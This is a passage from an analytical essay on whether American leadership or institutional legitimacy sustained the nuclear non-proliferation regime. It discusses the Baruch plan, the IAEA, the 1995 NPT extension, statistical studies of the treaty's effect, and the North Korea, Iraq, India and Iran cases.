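But the episode fits the claim badly. American leadership was half-hearted, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control. The plan also had plenty of support, since ten of the 12 governments voted for it. It lacked the consent of the Soviet Union, which probably would not have accepted any plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945.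 According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

The NPT also suggests that unfairness was not the decisive problem with Baruch's plan. The treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, set no date for giving them up, and left the veto in place. It was no fairer than Baruch's plan in those respects, yet Moscow helped to write it. By then the Soviet Union was one of the nuclear powers the treaty favored, and Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. This is better evidence that the superpowers colluded than that legitimacy mattered.

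The Soviet archives show some concern for how other governments saw Moscow. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose any verification. Stalin soon told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. He also approved a proposal for inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Stalin changed his proposals for the sake of appearances, but he did not slow down his bomb programme.

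### Atoms for Peace and the early IAEA

Eisenhower's proposal, Atoms for Peace, was much less ambitious. In December 1953 he suggested that governments contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would make it available for peaceful use. NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021) points out that people sometimes confuse Atoms for Peace with the NPT because both encouraged technology transfers and international safeguards. But a country that accepted help through the new agency was barred only from using that help to make weapons, and could still build a bomb with other material.

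The IAEA was slow to begin inspecting. *Inspectors for Peace*, the Arms Control Association's review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, says the founders struggled to explain how verification would work in practice. The agency hired its first inspector two years after it opened and carried out its first safeguards inspection in 1962. By then France had tested a bomb, and China soon followed. Neither country had made the agency a promise that its inspectors could have enforced.

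Backovsky and Bryson predict that an institution without a leader will achieve little. The early IAEA was weak, but it is not quite an example of this because it had some American backing. The United States had proposed the agency and later gave it the job of inspecting nuclear material that America had supplied under its own agreements with other countries. The agency mainly lacked a general promise by governments not to build weapons and, until the early 1960s, Soviet support for safeguards. It also had limited legitimacy, because many developing countries saw inspections as a way for the great powers to restrict their access to nuclear technology.

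American leadership also added to the problem inspectors later had to deal with. The US campaign to make nuclear technology widely available helped create a trusted agency, but it also helped some countries get closer to a bomb. India's 1974 test, for instance, relied on imports meant for peaceful use.

The claim about a grace period holds up better. The superpowers found it hard to agree on inspections under the NPT, so an existing agency with trained staff and a decade of experience must have helped. Nobody had planned this; officials at first saw IAEA safeguards as a stopgap until governments agreed on disarmament.

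However, calling the agency "ready" in 1970 overstates its abilities. Iraq later showed that it was poor at finding what governments hid, and even in 1995 many members had no safeguards agreement in force. The IAEA developed at least as much after 1970 as before. Its history shows that an inspectorate needs time to develop, but not that it must be fully developed before a treaty can rely on it.

### Making the treaty permanent in 1995

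The NPT came close to being permanent from the start. Neither the American draft of 1965 nor the Soviet draft of 1967 had a time limit. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* shows that America's European allies forced the superpowers to accept one. West Germany worried about its industry and wanted a term of five to ten years. An Italian delegate warned against imprisoning future generations in "an iron corset". The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

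By 1995 the allies had come to support extending the treaty indefinitely, and the main opposition came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of states that had stayed out of the Cold War blocs. Many of them wanted to keep the treaty but also wanted leverage over the nuclear powers. One idea was a rolling extension, which would renew the treaty for a series of fixed periods. Under a "red-light" version it would continue unless members voted to stop it, and under a "green-light" version it would lapse unless they voted to continue. Another idea was to make the extension conditional on progress towards disarmament. Onderco notes that indefinite extension was not most countries' first choice.

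Attendance mattered because an extension needed a majority of all the parties, not just of those present. Only 84 of 140 parties had attended the previous conference, in 1990. With that turnout, an extension would have needed votes from 71 of the 84, or more than five in six. Craig and colleagues describe how American officials got the extension conference moved from Geneva to New York, where more small states have diplomatic missions, and persuaded absentees to attend. According to Rauf and Johnson's *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, 174 of the 178 parties took part.

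President Clinton sent tough messages to Egypt and Mexico, and his secretary of state pointed out that an American-led aid package had just saved Mexico's economy from collapse. The United States also maintained that the treaty would stay in force if the conference failed to agree, so governments that blocked a decision would annoy Washington and gain nothing.

On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, as part of a package of three decisions and a resolution (PIR Center, 2025). One decision strengthened the treaty's regular reviews. Another set out disarmament goals, including a treaty banning all nuclear tests, a ban on producing material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. The resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

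Onderco finds the usual explanations for this result incomplete. The United States could not have coerced all its opponents. The benefits of a treaty explain why members kept it, but not why they made it permanent. And if members mainly wanted a fair outcome, they could have chosen fairer options, such as a conditional extension. He argues instead that the United States had unique connections to other well-connected players, who could win over governments that Washington could not.

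European governments used the EU's economic weight to press their neighbours. In South Africa, diplomats favoured a green-light rolling extension and the ruling party wanted a single short one. Deputy president Thabo Mbeki overruled both after meeting the American vice president, Al Gore, in February 1995, and his decision helped split the Non-Aligned Movement. Egypt, which had influence with the Arab states, negotiated the resolution on the Middle East directly with the United States and got it in return for letting the extension pass without a vote.

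Craig and colleagues agree that these connections mattered but think the United States had them because it was the only superpower left. They regard the concessions as a way for the losers to save face. Mexico's ambassador, Miguel Marín-Bosch, said that countries used to play in the stadium of the Cold War and were now "playing in Yankee Stadium".

The success of the 1995 conference does not prove that both factors were necessary, even though both were present. The last opponents gave way once it was clear that the United States would win a vote, so the extension probably did not depend on the final concessions. Those concessions secured an extension *without* a vote. If American officials had cared only about the legal result, they could have ignored Egypt and won the vote. They bargained instead, which suggests they thought a permanent treaty would be worth less if they imposed it on a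 large and angry minority.

But the nuclear powers gave little in return for the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995. Governments signed a test ban in 1996, but it has never come into force, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Negotiations on a ban on producing weapons material have not begun. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) records that the conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, hoped the new reviews would help members hold the nuclear powers to their duty to disarm. The reviews have not done so, yet the treaty is still in force more than 30 years after the extension. It may need less legitimacy than Backovsky and Bryson think, or its legitimacy may be wearing away slowly, as the 2017 ban treaty and the failure of the 2026 review conference might suggest.

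### Four supports of the regime

"Legitimacy" and "leadership" are broad terms, so it helps to ask what each contributed to particular parts of the regime. Gibbons and the political scientist Stephen Herzog identify four things that have sustained it: wide membership, the ability to adapt, enforcement and fairness. They compare these to the ingredients of bread, since a good loaf contains most of them but not necessarily all. This is a looser claim than Backovsky and Bryson's, because a regime might manage with less of one factor if it had enough of the others.

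Countries joined the NPT mostly because of American leadership. Indonesia, for example, showed little interest in the treaty until it wanted nuclear power reactors. By then the United States had made it harder for countries outside the treaty to import nuclear technology, and in 1978 an Indonesian minister told parliament that ratifying would help the country get foreign aid. The United States also sought small countries as members. According to an American government report from 1980, each new member widened the gap between members and non-members by two, which isolated the hold-outs further. That tactic works only if staying outside is embarrassing, so it relied partly on the treaty's standing.

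The regime adapted by adding the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s and the Additional Protocol in the 1990s. The United States led both efforts, with Moscow's cooperation. The suppliers could act among themselves, but the Additional Protocol's tougher inspections also needed an agency to carry them out and governments willing to let its inspectors in. American leadership has achieved less recently. In 2010 the United States proposed making it harder for countries to withdraw from the NPT, as North Korea had, but the proposal failed without support from Russia and China.

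The regime relies on the institution to detect cheating and on powerful states to punish it. In Taiwan, for example, inspectors found the discrepancies and the American ambassador delivered the threat. Leadership is worse at providing fairness than any of the regime's other supports. The institution provides some fairness by giving members a say and applying common rules to the non-nuclear states, but the treaty limits how fair the institution can be by dividing members into two classes.

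Leadership and legitimacy can also weaken each other. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made the regime more effective but also made it look less fair, because many developing countries thought the group broke the NPT's promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Gibbons and Herzog expect the rise of China and the return of Russian power to make it harder for the regime to gain members, adapt its rules and enforce them. The regime might still become fairer, because smaller states would have more bargaining power.

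Their account gives leadership the larger role in three of the four supports. It fits the claim that both factors mattered, but it does not suggest that they mattered equally.

### Can a hegemon manufacture legitimacy?

The strongest objection to Backovsky and Bryson is that American leadership may have been the only cause. The United States proposed the IAEA, wrote much of the NPT with the Soviet Union, recruited members and organised the campaign to make the treaty permanent. If the institution's legitimacy came from American power, then the institution was a means of exercising that power rather than a separate cause. Craig and colleagues take a similar view of the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995. They cite the historian E. H. Carr, who argued that international institutions present the interests of the dominant group as those of the whole world. American officials did this when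 they described the extension as a gift to future generations.

One answer is that an institution can be necessary even if a hegemon created it, just as an army can need a bridge it built itself to cross a river. This answer preserves the claim that the institution was necessary, but it requires accepting that leadership came first and that a sufficiently powerful leader could produce legitimacy whenever it liked.

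A powerful state can create an agency but cannot make other governments trust it. If they think the agency is a tool of Washington, they will trust its reports no more than Washington's own statements. Even open American support for a position can make it harder for others to adopt. A member of the South African delegation in 1995, describing the problem of reaching a view for your own reasons and then finding that the United States shares it, asked, "How do you avoid the impression that you caved in?" To create an agency that others believe, a hegemon has to give up some control over it and accept that it will sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions, as the IAEA did over Iraq in 2003. Backovsky and Bryson cite that episode as notable evidence of the agency's independence. Legitimacy is therefore at least partly a separate cause from American leadership, since a hegemon cannot secure it while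 keeping full control.

Craig and colleagues would reply that the regime did not need to persuade anyone, since many governments in 1995 thought the treaty unjust and went along with it anyway. This is a good point about membership, because a government can sign a treaty under pressure while resenting it. It is much less convincing about inspection. A government that joined the NPT because Washington threatened it would still need evidence from someone it trusts to believe that its neighbour has no secret weapons programme.

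## Whether more states would have built the bomb without the regime

If few governments wanted the bomb, American threats, superpower deals and trusted inspectors can't have prevented much proliferation. CSIS traces this doubt partly to the political scientist Richard Betts, who regards the NPT as an effect of non-proliferation rather than a cause. He thinks governments signed it because they had already decided to go without nuclear weapons.

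"Without the regime" can mean without the treaty, or without both the treaty and American and Soviet pressure on other countries not to build the bomb. The boldest sceptics think the number of nuclear-armed states would have stayed low even in the second case. The statistical studies estimate only the treaty's effect.

### Governments with little use for a bomb

Many governments with dangerous enemies did not build nuclear weapons. Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* compares Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, North Korea, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Libya and Egypt. Since the late 1960s, the normal choice in East Asia has been to give up nuclear weapons, with North Korea as the exception. In the Middle East it has been to pursue them, with Egypt as the exception. Theories that states build the bomb because they are insecure cannot easily explain this difference, and according to the Wilson Center's *Book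 Launch--Nuclear Logics*, Solingen finds that such theories predict far more nuclear states than there are.

Solingen's own explanation is about how leaders stay in power. Some depend on economic growth through trade and foreign investment. In *Author's Response*, Solingen argues that these leaders have reason to avoid the economic, political and reputational damage of acquiring the bomb. Leaders who reject the global economy have less to lose, and a nuclear programme may please the soldiers, protected industries and nationalists who support them.

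South Korea only partly fits this theory. Solingen and Malnight (2023) point out in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?* that President Park Chung-hee turned the country towards the world economy in 1964. He still started a weapons programme in the early 1970s. The theory better explains why he stopped. Park's plans for growth needed foreign loans and technology, so the American threat to withhold finance for reactors was serious. But in that case the penalty for going nuclear came from Washington. France tested a bomb in 1960, soon after helping to found the European common market, and its trade did not suffer much. Trade makes a government easier to punish if other states are willing to do so.

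Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that few leaders want the bomb, because most find the consequences of going nuclear too uncertain to take the risk. The exceptions are what he calls oppositional nationalists, who see a foreign enemy as implacably hostile and their own nation as at least its equal. They fear the enemy enough to want the bomb urgently, and are proud enough of their nation to believe it can build one.

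Australia is one of Hymans's cases. John Gorton, prime minister from 1968 to 1971, wanted to keep the option of a bomb and backed a reactor that could have made plutonium for one. His government signed the NPT in 1970 but did not ratify it. His successor shelved the reactor, and a new Labor government ratified the treaty in 1973. Kaplow's *Membership* uses archives on Australia's and Switzerland's decisions to argue that governments waited to commit to the treaty until they had signs that it would work. The sequence of prime ministers fits Hymans's argument well, though Gorton's successors also had more evidence that other countries were joining.

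Hymans's second book, *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), is about leaders who tried to build the bomb and failed. By his count, all seven countries that began a dedicated weapons project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average. Hymans blames bad management. Many of the later projects were in countries where the ruler could override any institution, and rulers like Saddam Hussein bullied their scientists, set impossible deadlines and promoted loyalists.

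However, the NPT also came into force in 1970, and tighter export controls soon followed. A badly run project is more likely to succeed if it can buy a complete plant from France. Libya is still good evidence for Hymans's argument. It bought centrifuge parts and even a warhead design from a Pakistani smuggling network, but never came close to building a bomb.

John Mueller goes furthest, arguing in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that nuclear weapons are expensive, alarm the neighbours and are useless for nearly everything a government wants to do. He therefore finds their slow spread unsurprising. Canada took part in the wartime bomb project and could have built its own weapons early on, but saw no point. Mueller also thinks the campaign against proliferation has done more harm than proliferation, because fear of an Iraqi bomb helped justify sanctions and then a war.

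Canada is a convenient example for Mueller because it shares a continent with the United States and could count on American protection. He has more trouble explaining why most of the governments that answered the UN secretary-general in 1962 made their own restraint depend on their neighbours'. If they meant it, demand for the bomb was low partly because governments were confident that others would go without, and without the regime it might have been much higher.

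The sceptics are still right that most of the treaty's members would not have built the bomb anyway. Bleek's list includes about 21 countries that showed some interest in nuclear weapons but never got them, and these are the countries most likely to have built them without the regime. Some would have dropped the idea anyway, but Taiwan and South Korea probably would not have, at least not when they did. A few countries with no recorded interest might also have built the bomb if their neighbours had. A reasonable guess is that the regime and the pressure behind it kept several countries from getting nuclear weapons, perhaps as many as a dozen, but far fewer than a hundred.

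### How a treaty that does nothing can appear to work

Checking that guess by comparing the treaty's members with the countries outside it can make a useless treaty look effective, because governments choose whether to join.

In a hypothetical world of 100 states, 20 want a bomb and 80 do not. Someone proposes a treaty against the bomb. Of the 80 uninterested states, 76 join, because they give up nothing by joining and it makes them look good. Only four of the 20 states that want a bomb join, perhaps to get reactors. The treaty changes nobody's plans, so all 20 start a weapons programme.

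A researcher who compares the two groups finds programmes in four of the 80 members (5 per cent) and 16 of the 20 non-members (80 per cent). Membership seems to make a programme sixteen times less likely, but there would also have been 20 programmes without the treaty.

If the researcher knew which states wanted the bomb, they could compare members and non-members within that group and would correctly conclude that the treaty had no effect. All four members that want the bomb have programmes, and so do all 16 non-members that want it.

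Governments hide their wish for a bomb, so a researcher has to rely on something visible, such as a hostile neighbour. Suppose 40 of the 100 states have a hostile neighbour, including all 20 that want a bomb, and that 18 of the 20 that don't want one have joined the treaty. Among these 40 states, four of the 22 members have programmes (18 per cent), compared with 16 of the 18 non-members (89 per cent). Comparing only these states reduces the false effect from a factor of sixteen to about five, but does not remove it.

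The real treaty attracted members in roughly this way. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among the states that stayed out at first, and four of these six went on to have nuclear weapons.

Selection can also work in the other direction. The United States pressed hardest for signatures from countries that might build a bomb, such as West Germany, Japan and South Korea. If that pressure left members more tempted to build one than non-members, a simple comparison of the two groups would understate what the treaty did. Nobody can tell in advance which distortion is larger.

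Kaplow (2015) argues that a government's choices across several nonproliferation agreements can reveal what it wants. Other governments learn little from a signature on the NPT alone, because nearly every state has signed, but they learn more when a signatory refuses a string of related agreements. Kaplow combines these choices into what he calls a nonproliferation score. Other governments can use the same pattern to decide whom to watch and whom to press, so a treaty that merely sorts states, without changing any signatory's mind, might still help to prevent a bomb.

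### Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, lists 13 earlier statistical studies of the treaty's relationship with proliferation. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu then analyzed data from 1970 to 2000, trying to correct for the fact that states choose whether to join.

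They worked with country-years, such as Sweden in 1972 or Egypt in 1985. For each one, they estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the NPT. The estimate builds on Lupu's earlier method, which uses the other treaties a government has joined to infer how willing it is to make such commitments. The estimated probability is meant to stand in for the government's attitude to giving up the bomb, which can't be observed directly.

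They then matched country-years that were very similar in this probability and in other respects, except that one country had joined the treaty and the other had not. Suppose two countries each had a 70 per cent chance of having ratified by 1975, but one had not because its parliament was slow. If the two then behaved differently, the treaty is a more believable explanation than it would be for a difference between, say, Ireland and Pakistan.

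A regression on the matched sample estimated the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members, nearly six times as high. Members were also less likely to acquire the weapons. In CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Danny Bressler calls the study the most advanced attempt to identify the treaty's effect.

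The percentages are ambiguous because "pursuing" could mean either starting a programme in a given year or having one under way. The treaty had very roughly 120 members on average between 1970 and 2000, which makes about 3,700 country-years. If a typical member had a 1.14 per cent chance of starting a programme each year, members would have started about 40 of them. Bleek counts only 17 programmes started by all countries since the 1930s. The percentages must therefore either include programmes that were already running or be starting rates for states unusually likely to want a bomb.

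The difference matters for how impressive the result is. If a high-risk state has a 6.65 per cent chance of starting a programme each year, its chance of starting one within ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.0665)¹⁰ ≈ 50%.

A similar state inside the treaty, with an annual chance of 1.14 per cent, has about an 11 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme within ten years. That would be a very large effect on the countries that matter most. But if the annual percentages include programmes already under way, this calculation is invalid, because a long programme is counted again every year. The gap between 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members could then come partly from members ending their programmes sooner, which is also valuable but is different from preventing programmes from starting.

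Under either reading, multiplying the difference by 190 members would not give the number of bombs prevented, because most members were never at high risk and not every programme ends in a weapon.

Fuhrmann and Lupu also tested how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to overturn their result, if it made states both more likely to join the treaty and less likely to seek the bomb. According to Bressler, its effect would have to be quite large to change the direction of their findings.

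This eases concern about most omissions and small errors in the data, such as a slightly wrong figure for a country's wealth. A secret decision to build a bomb is a greater concern, because it could strongly affect both whether a government ratifies and what it does next. A hidden factor too weak to reverse the result could also still account for a good part of it. The study makes it hard to believe that the treaty had no effect, but the true effect may be much smaller than a factor of six.

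### Whether anyone can measure the effect

Bressler doubts that statistics will ever settle the question. The ideal experiment would rerun history without the treaty and count the nuclear states. The next best would assign membership at random, so that members and non-members differed only by chance. Neither is possible, and researchers cannot tell from the data why each member joined.

Some members of the treaty never wanted a bomb. Others wanted one but signed reluctantly because allies pressed them, they hoped to get nuclear technology, or they feared becoming outcasts. Inspections and the threat of sanctions then made it harder for them to build one. In a third group, a leader who wants a bomb takes office after a predecessor has signed, and expelling the inspectors would reveal the plan. The treaty restrains only the last two groups, but all three have reason to say they never wanted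 nuclear weapons.

Bressler calls this a "fundamentally unidentified question", a term from the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke. No amount of data of the existing kind would answer it. An instrumental variable might help, meaning something that pushed countries to join the regime for reasons unrelated to their interest in the bomb, but a good example is hard to think of. American lobbying would not work, because Washington lobbied hardest where it most feared a bomb.

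The data are also poor. Governments keep weapons programmes secret, so historians disagree about when they began and ended and sometimes about whether they existed. With so few cases, reclassifying one or two can change a study's conclusion.

Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) shows how little the wider statistical literature has established. Bell tested 31 variables that scholars had used to explain proliferation, in many combinations, to see which stayed associated with it whatever else was in the model. He also built models on part of the data and tested whether they could predict the rest. Only a minority of the variables explained existing patterns well, and even fewer improved prediction.

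Solingen and Malnight largely agree, but add that a poor result may reflect a poor measure. Solingen's theory is about whether the ruling coalition *wants* to join the world economy, but researchers often test it using a country's trade as a share of its economy. South Korea traded very little in 1964, when Park chose to join the world economy. A weak correlation for trade therefore does not refute Solingen, and a weak correlation for NPT membership would not show that the treaty failed.

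Later statistical work has mostly moved on to other questions. Kaplow's *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) tests whether the causes of proliferation stay the same over time. It builds models on one span of years, checks how well they predict other periods, and repeats this for successive spans. The causes seem to have shifted, so Fuhrmann and Lupu's percentages may not apply to the present. Their data end in 2000, before North Korea left the treaty and while American power was near its peak.

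Even a perfectly matched comparison of members and non-members could miss the treaty's main benefit. One reason is that, as Coe and Vaynman point out, the superpowers also pressed states outside the treaty. Kaplow's work on reciprocity suggests another. If a government's restraint depends on what others do, a country outside the treaty can feel safer because its neighbours have joined.

In the example of the 100 states, suppose the treaty now reassures half of the 20 that want a bomb, whether or not they have joined. Two of the four that joined give up their plans, as do eight of the 16 that stayed out, so the treaty has prevented ten programmes. But a researcher who knew which states had wanted a bomb would find that half went ahead in each group, and would conclude that membership made no difference.

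Bressler cautiously credits the treaty with limiting proliferation. He thinks Fuhrmann and Lupu's results are strong evidence if the bias from hidden factors is small, and he recommends detailed case studies to learn what governments wanted. His view seems right, because the statistics and the case studies have different weaknesses, yet both suggest that something restrained a modest number of countries seriously interested in nuclear weapons.

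### Why a good estimate would still leave the cause open

Even if the estimate is sound and joining the NPT makes a high-risk state several times less likely to pursue the bomb, Backovsky and Bryson's critics could still credit the United States with the entire reduction.

A government that joins makes a promise it may feel bound to keep, lets in inspectors who may catch it cheating, and gives Washington a clear violation to punish if it does cheat. Comparing members with non-members measures the combined effect of all three. The figures could be 1.14 and 6.65 per cent whether every member stayed non-nuclear out of respect for the rule or privately despised the rule and feared American sanctions.

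In Bressler's account, allies pressure a reluctant state to sign the treaty, inspectors watch it afterwards, and powerful countries stand ready to punish it. Bressler counts the state's restraint as an effect of the treaty, which is statistically reasonable, but a historian could attribute the same restraint to American power.

Enforcement itself mixes American power with the norm against proliferation. Gibbons thinks President Barack Obama persuaded much of the world to impose repeated sanctions on Iran both because of what the United States could offer or threaten and because other governments thought Iran was behaving wrongly. If those sanctions deterred another member from starting a programme, both the norm and American power deserve credit. *The End of Inhibition?* attributes the success of American policy to material power, to bipartisan agreement that made American promises credible,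 and to the "normative legitimacy" of the United States. On this account, some of the legitimacy that helped the regime belonged to the country leading it.

To separate the effects of American power and the treaty, researchers need cases where one changed and the other did not. Nicholas Miller's study of sanctions does this for American power by dividing states according to their dependence on Washington. Researchers could study the treaty with the same division. If joining it is associated with restraint only among countries that depend on the United States, American enforcement probably explains the restraint. If the association is just as strong among countries over which Washington has little leverage, then inspection, reassurance or belief in the rule must matter.

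To detect this, a model needs an interaction term, which lets the treaty's effect vary with dependence. Solingen and Malnight complain that most models in the field omit such terms and add up separate effects, which makes the averages they report close to useless. But even with the term, there are few cases to study. Splitting Hymans's ten projects since 1970 by membership and by dependence on Washington leaves two or three in each group, and moving a single country to another group could reverse the answer.

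Changes in the institution also provide evidence. *Membership* finds that American pressure is a poor explanation for when states joined, and that the regime's apparent effectiveness is a better one. This is some of the best evidence against crediting the United States alone. However, Kaplow measures effectiveness partly by how well the rules were enforced, and the United States did much of the enforcing. A cleaner test would use only measures of effectiveness that do not directly depend on American power, such as how many of a country's neighbours had accepted inspections.

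Neither approach would isolate the effect of legitimacy, because a government reassured by inspections is still calculating its own advantage. The best evidence of belief in the rule is documents, especially private ones written before a decision, when officials had no need to defend it in public. If ministers ruled out a bomb because it would break a promise, without mentioning sanctions, aid or protection, that would be evidence that legitimacy mattered. The Japanese papers come closest to a test so far, and they mostly show officials weighing consequences. Papers from neutral countries with no American guarantee would be more informative, because the United States had less to threaten them with.

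The Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* warns that more countries are debating whether they need a deterrent while the technical barriers to building one erode. Some of them are American allies that have begun to doubt American protection, and what they do may provide new evidence. If one of these allies starts a weapons programme while the treaty and its inspections remain in place, that would suggest the American guarantee had been restraining it. Continued restraint would be harder to interpret. It would suggest that American protection was not essential, but Solingen could attribute the restraint to trade, Hymans to the rarity of leaders who want a bomb, and Kaplow to confidence that the neighbours were keeping their promises.

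## What happened when the United States and the institution pulled apart

The effects of American power and the treaty are hard to separate statistically because the two usually pushed governments in the same direction. They diverged when Washington put off questions that inspectors wanted answered, when it went to war after inspectors had contradicted it, when it changed the rules for a friend, and when it left a deal that inspectors said was working. If American leadership restrained other countries, they should have responded in these cases to what Washington offered and threatened. They should instead have kept to the rules and believed the inspectors, even when Washington did not, if a legitimate institution restrained them. None of these cases is a proper experiment, because American policy often changed in response to something the other country had done.

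### North Korea

If the institution made non-proliferation succeed, we would expect the IAEA's discovery of North Korea's undeclared plutonium work to unite other governments, forcing North Korea to open its sites or face penalties. If American leadership was responsible, little would change until Washington made an offer or a threat.

The discovery achieved little by itself. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993. The council asked North Korea to reconsider leaving the NPT but imposed no sanctions, and China abstained even on that request. A year later North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its past plutonium production. The Clinton administration prepared to seek sanctions and drew up plans to bomb the site. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and in October 1994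 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would stay in the NPT and freeze its plutonium plants. In return it would get two power reactors less suited to making bombs, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished.

The agreement let inspectors watch the frozen plants, but it postponed what the IAEA most wanted, a full account of North Korea's past plutonium, until the first new reactor was well advanced. Washington had decided that stopping future production was more urgent. That was probably right, because the missing plutonium was enough for one or two bombs, while the frozen plants and two larger reactors under construction could eventually have made enough for dozens. But North Korea owed that account to the IAEA, and Washington had in effect allowed it to delay.

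The plutonium freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the treaty in January 2003 and separated the plutonium from the fuel it had unloaded in 1994. The board reported it to the Security Council again that February, but the council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

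North Korea was a treaty member throughout the freeze and the year of crisis before it, so membership cannot explain why plutonium production stopped and restarted. American policy explains the timing much better. But the enrichment work began while the United States was still delivering oil, so American inducements did not secure full compliance either. Washington also relied on IAEA inspectors to confirm that the plants stayed shut.

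This case supports the view that American leadership explains restraint, while the institution provides information. American leverage was limited because North Korea depended on China for much of its food and fuel, and Beijing would not cut them off. Miller's theory of sanctions predicts that pressure will fail against a country so independent of the United States. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that Washington also needed the cooperation of China, as North Korea's patron.

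### Iraq in 2003

If the IAEA had authority independent of American backing, it should have reported what it found even when Washington contradicted it, and other governments should have believed it. Otherwise, the agency should have given way or other governments should have stopped listening.

In November 2002 the Security Council voted unanimously to send inspectors back to Iraq after four years away. The Bush administration said Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Its evidence included aluminium tubes, supposedly for centrifuges to enrich uranium, and documents about a uranium purchase from Niger. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme. He said the tubes were probably for rockets and that the Niger documents were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded less than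 two weeks later. American investigators searched the country for more than a year and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

The IAEA proved independent of the United States. In 2003, the United States could not get a majority on the UN Security Council for a second resolution authorising war in Iraq, even though Mexico, Chile and several poorer members had good reasons to please it. These governments may have opposed the war for other reasons, so their refusal is only rough evidence that they trusted the IAEA. Better evidence comes from 2005, when the United States, the agency's largest donor, tried to deny ElBaradei a third term as its head, found little support even among allies, and gave up.

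But the inspectors did not stop the invasion. The United States prevailed through raw power, but this did not prevent proliferation, because Iraq had no nuclear programme left to stop. Iraq's nuclear disarmament in the 1990s fits both explanations, since the inspectors could do their work only because Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions.

Other governments drew different lessons from the invasion. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003. The Bush administration attributed this to fear of sharing Iraq's fate, but Libya had been negotiating for years to get sanctions lifted. North Korea's foreign ministry argued that accepting inspections had not saved Iraq from attack. If other governments come to believe that, the United States will have made inspectors' work harder everywhere by invading.

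### The exemption for India

India's case put the United States in conflict with the treaty's central bargain more than with the IAEA. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed that, except for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, its members would sell reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. India refused, so it could buy little. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on a way around the rule. India would separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. The United States would change its law and ask the suppliers' group to exempt India.

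The exemption for India should have seriously damaged the treaty if fairness holds it together. India would get the main material benefit of membership and keep its bombs, so members might wonder what they had gained by forgoing their own. If American power is what prevents proliferation, Washington should have obtained the exemption and other countries should have stayed non-nuclear, as long as American guarantees and threats to those countries had not changed.

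The suppliers' group decides by consensus, so any of its 45 members could have blocked the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for tougher conditions, and China also hesitated. The group approved the exemption on 6 September 2008, after intense American lobbying. ElBaradei supported the deal because it would bring more Indian reactors under inspection, and the IAEA's board had approved India's new safeguards agreement that August.

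No country left the NPT over India's exemption, and none is known to have started a weapons programme because of it. The damage was smaller and harder to measure. Pakistan wanted the same exemption, and China sold it more reactors, arguing that an earlier agreement already covered them. Non-aligned governments have complained ever since that a country outside the treaty got better terms than many inside it. Critics also pointed out that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons.

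The outcome favours the leadership explanation, but only modestly. Most NPT members had never wanted a bomb, so they had little to gain by leaving in protest. American influence also had limits. In 2016 the United States backed India's bid to join the suppliers' group, and China objected that India had not signed the NPT. China probably cared more about its own and Pakistan's rivalry with India than about the principle, but the treaty gave it a respectable reason to refuse, and the United States could not overcome its objection.

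### Iran before and after the American exit

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran comes closer to an experiment, because the United States left the deal while inspectors stayed in Iran. Iran had hidden parts of its nuclear programme for years before an exile group exposed two secret sites in 2002. When the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, Russia and China voted in favour and then supported several rounds of sanctions.

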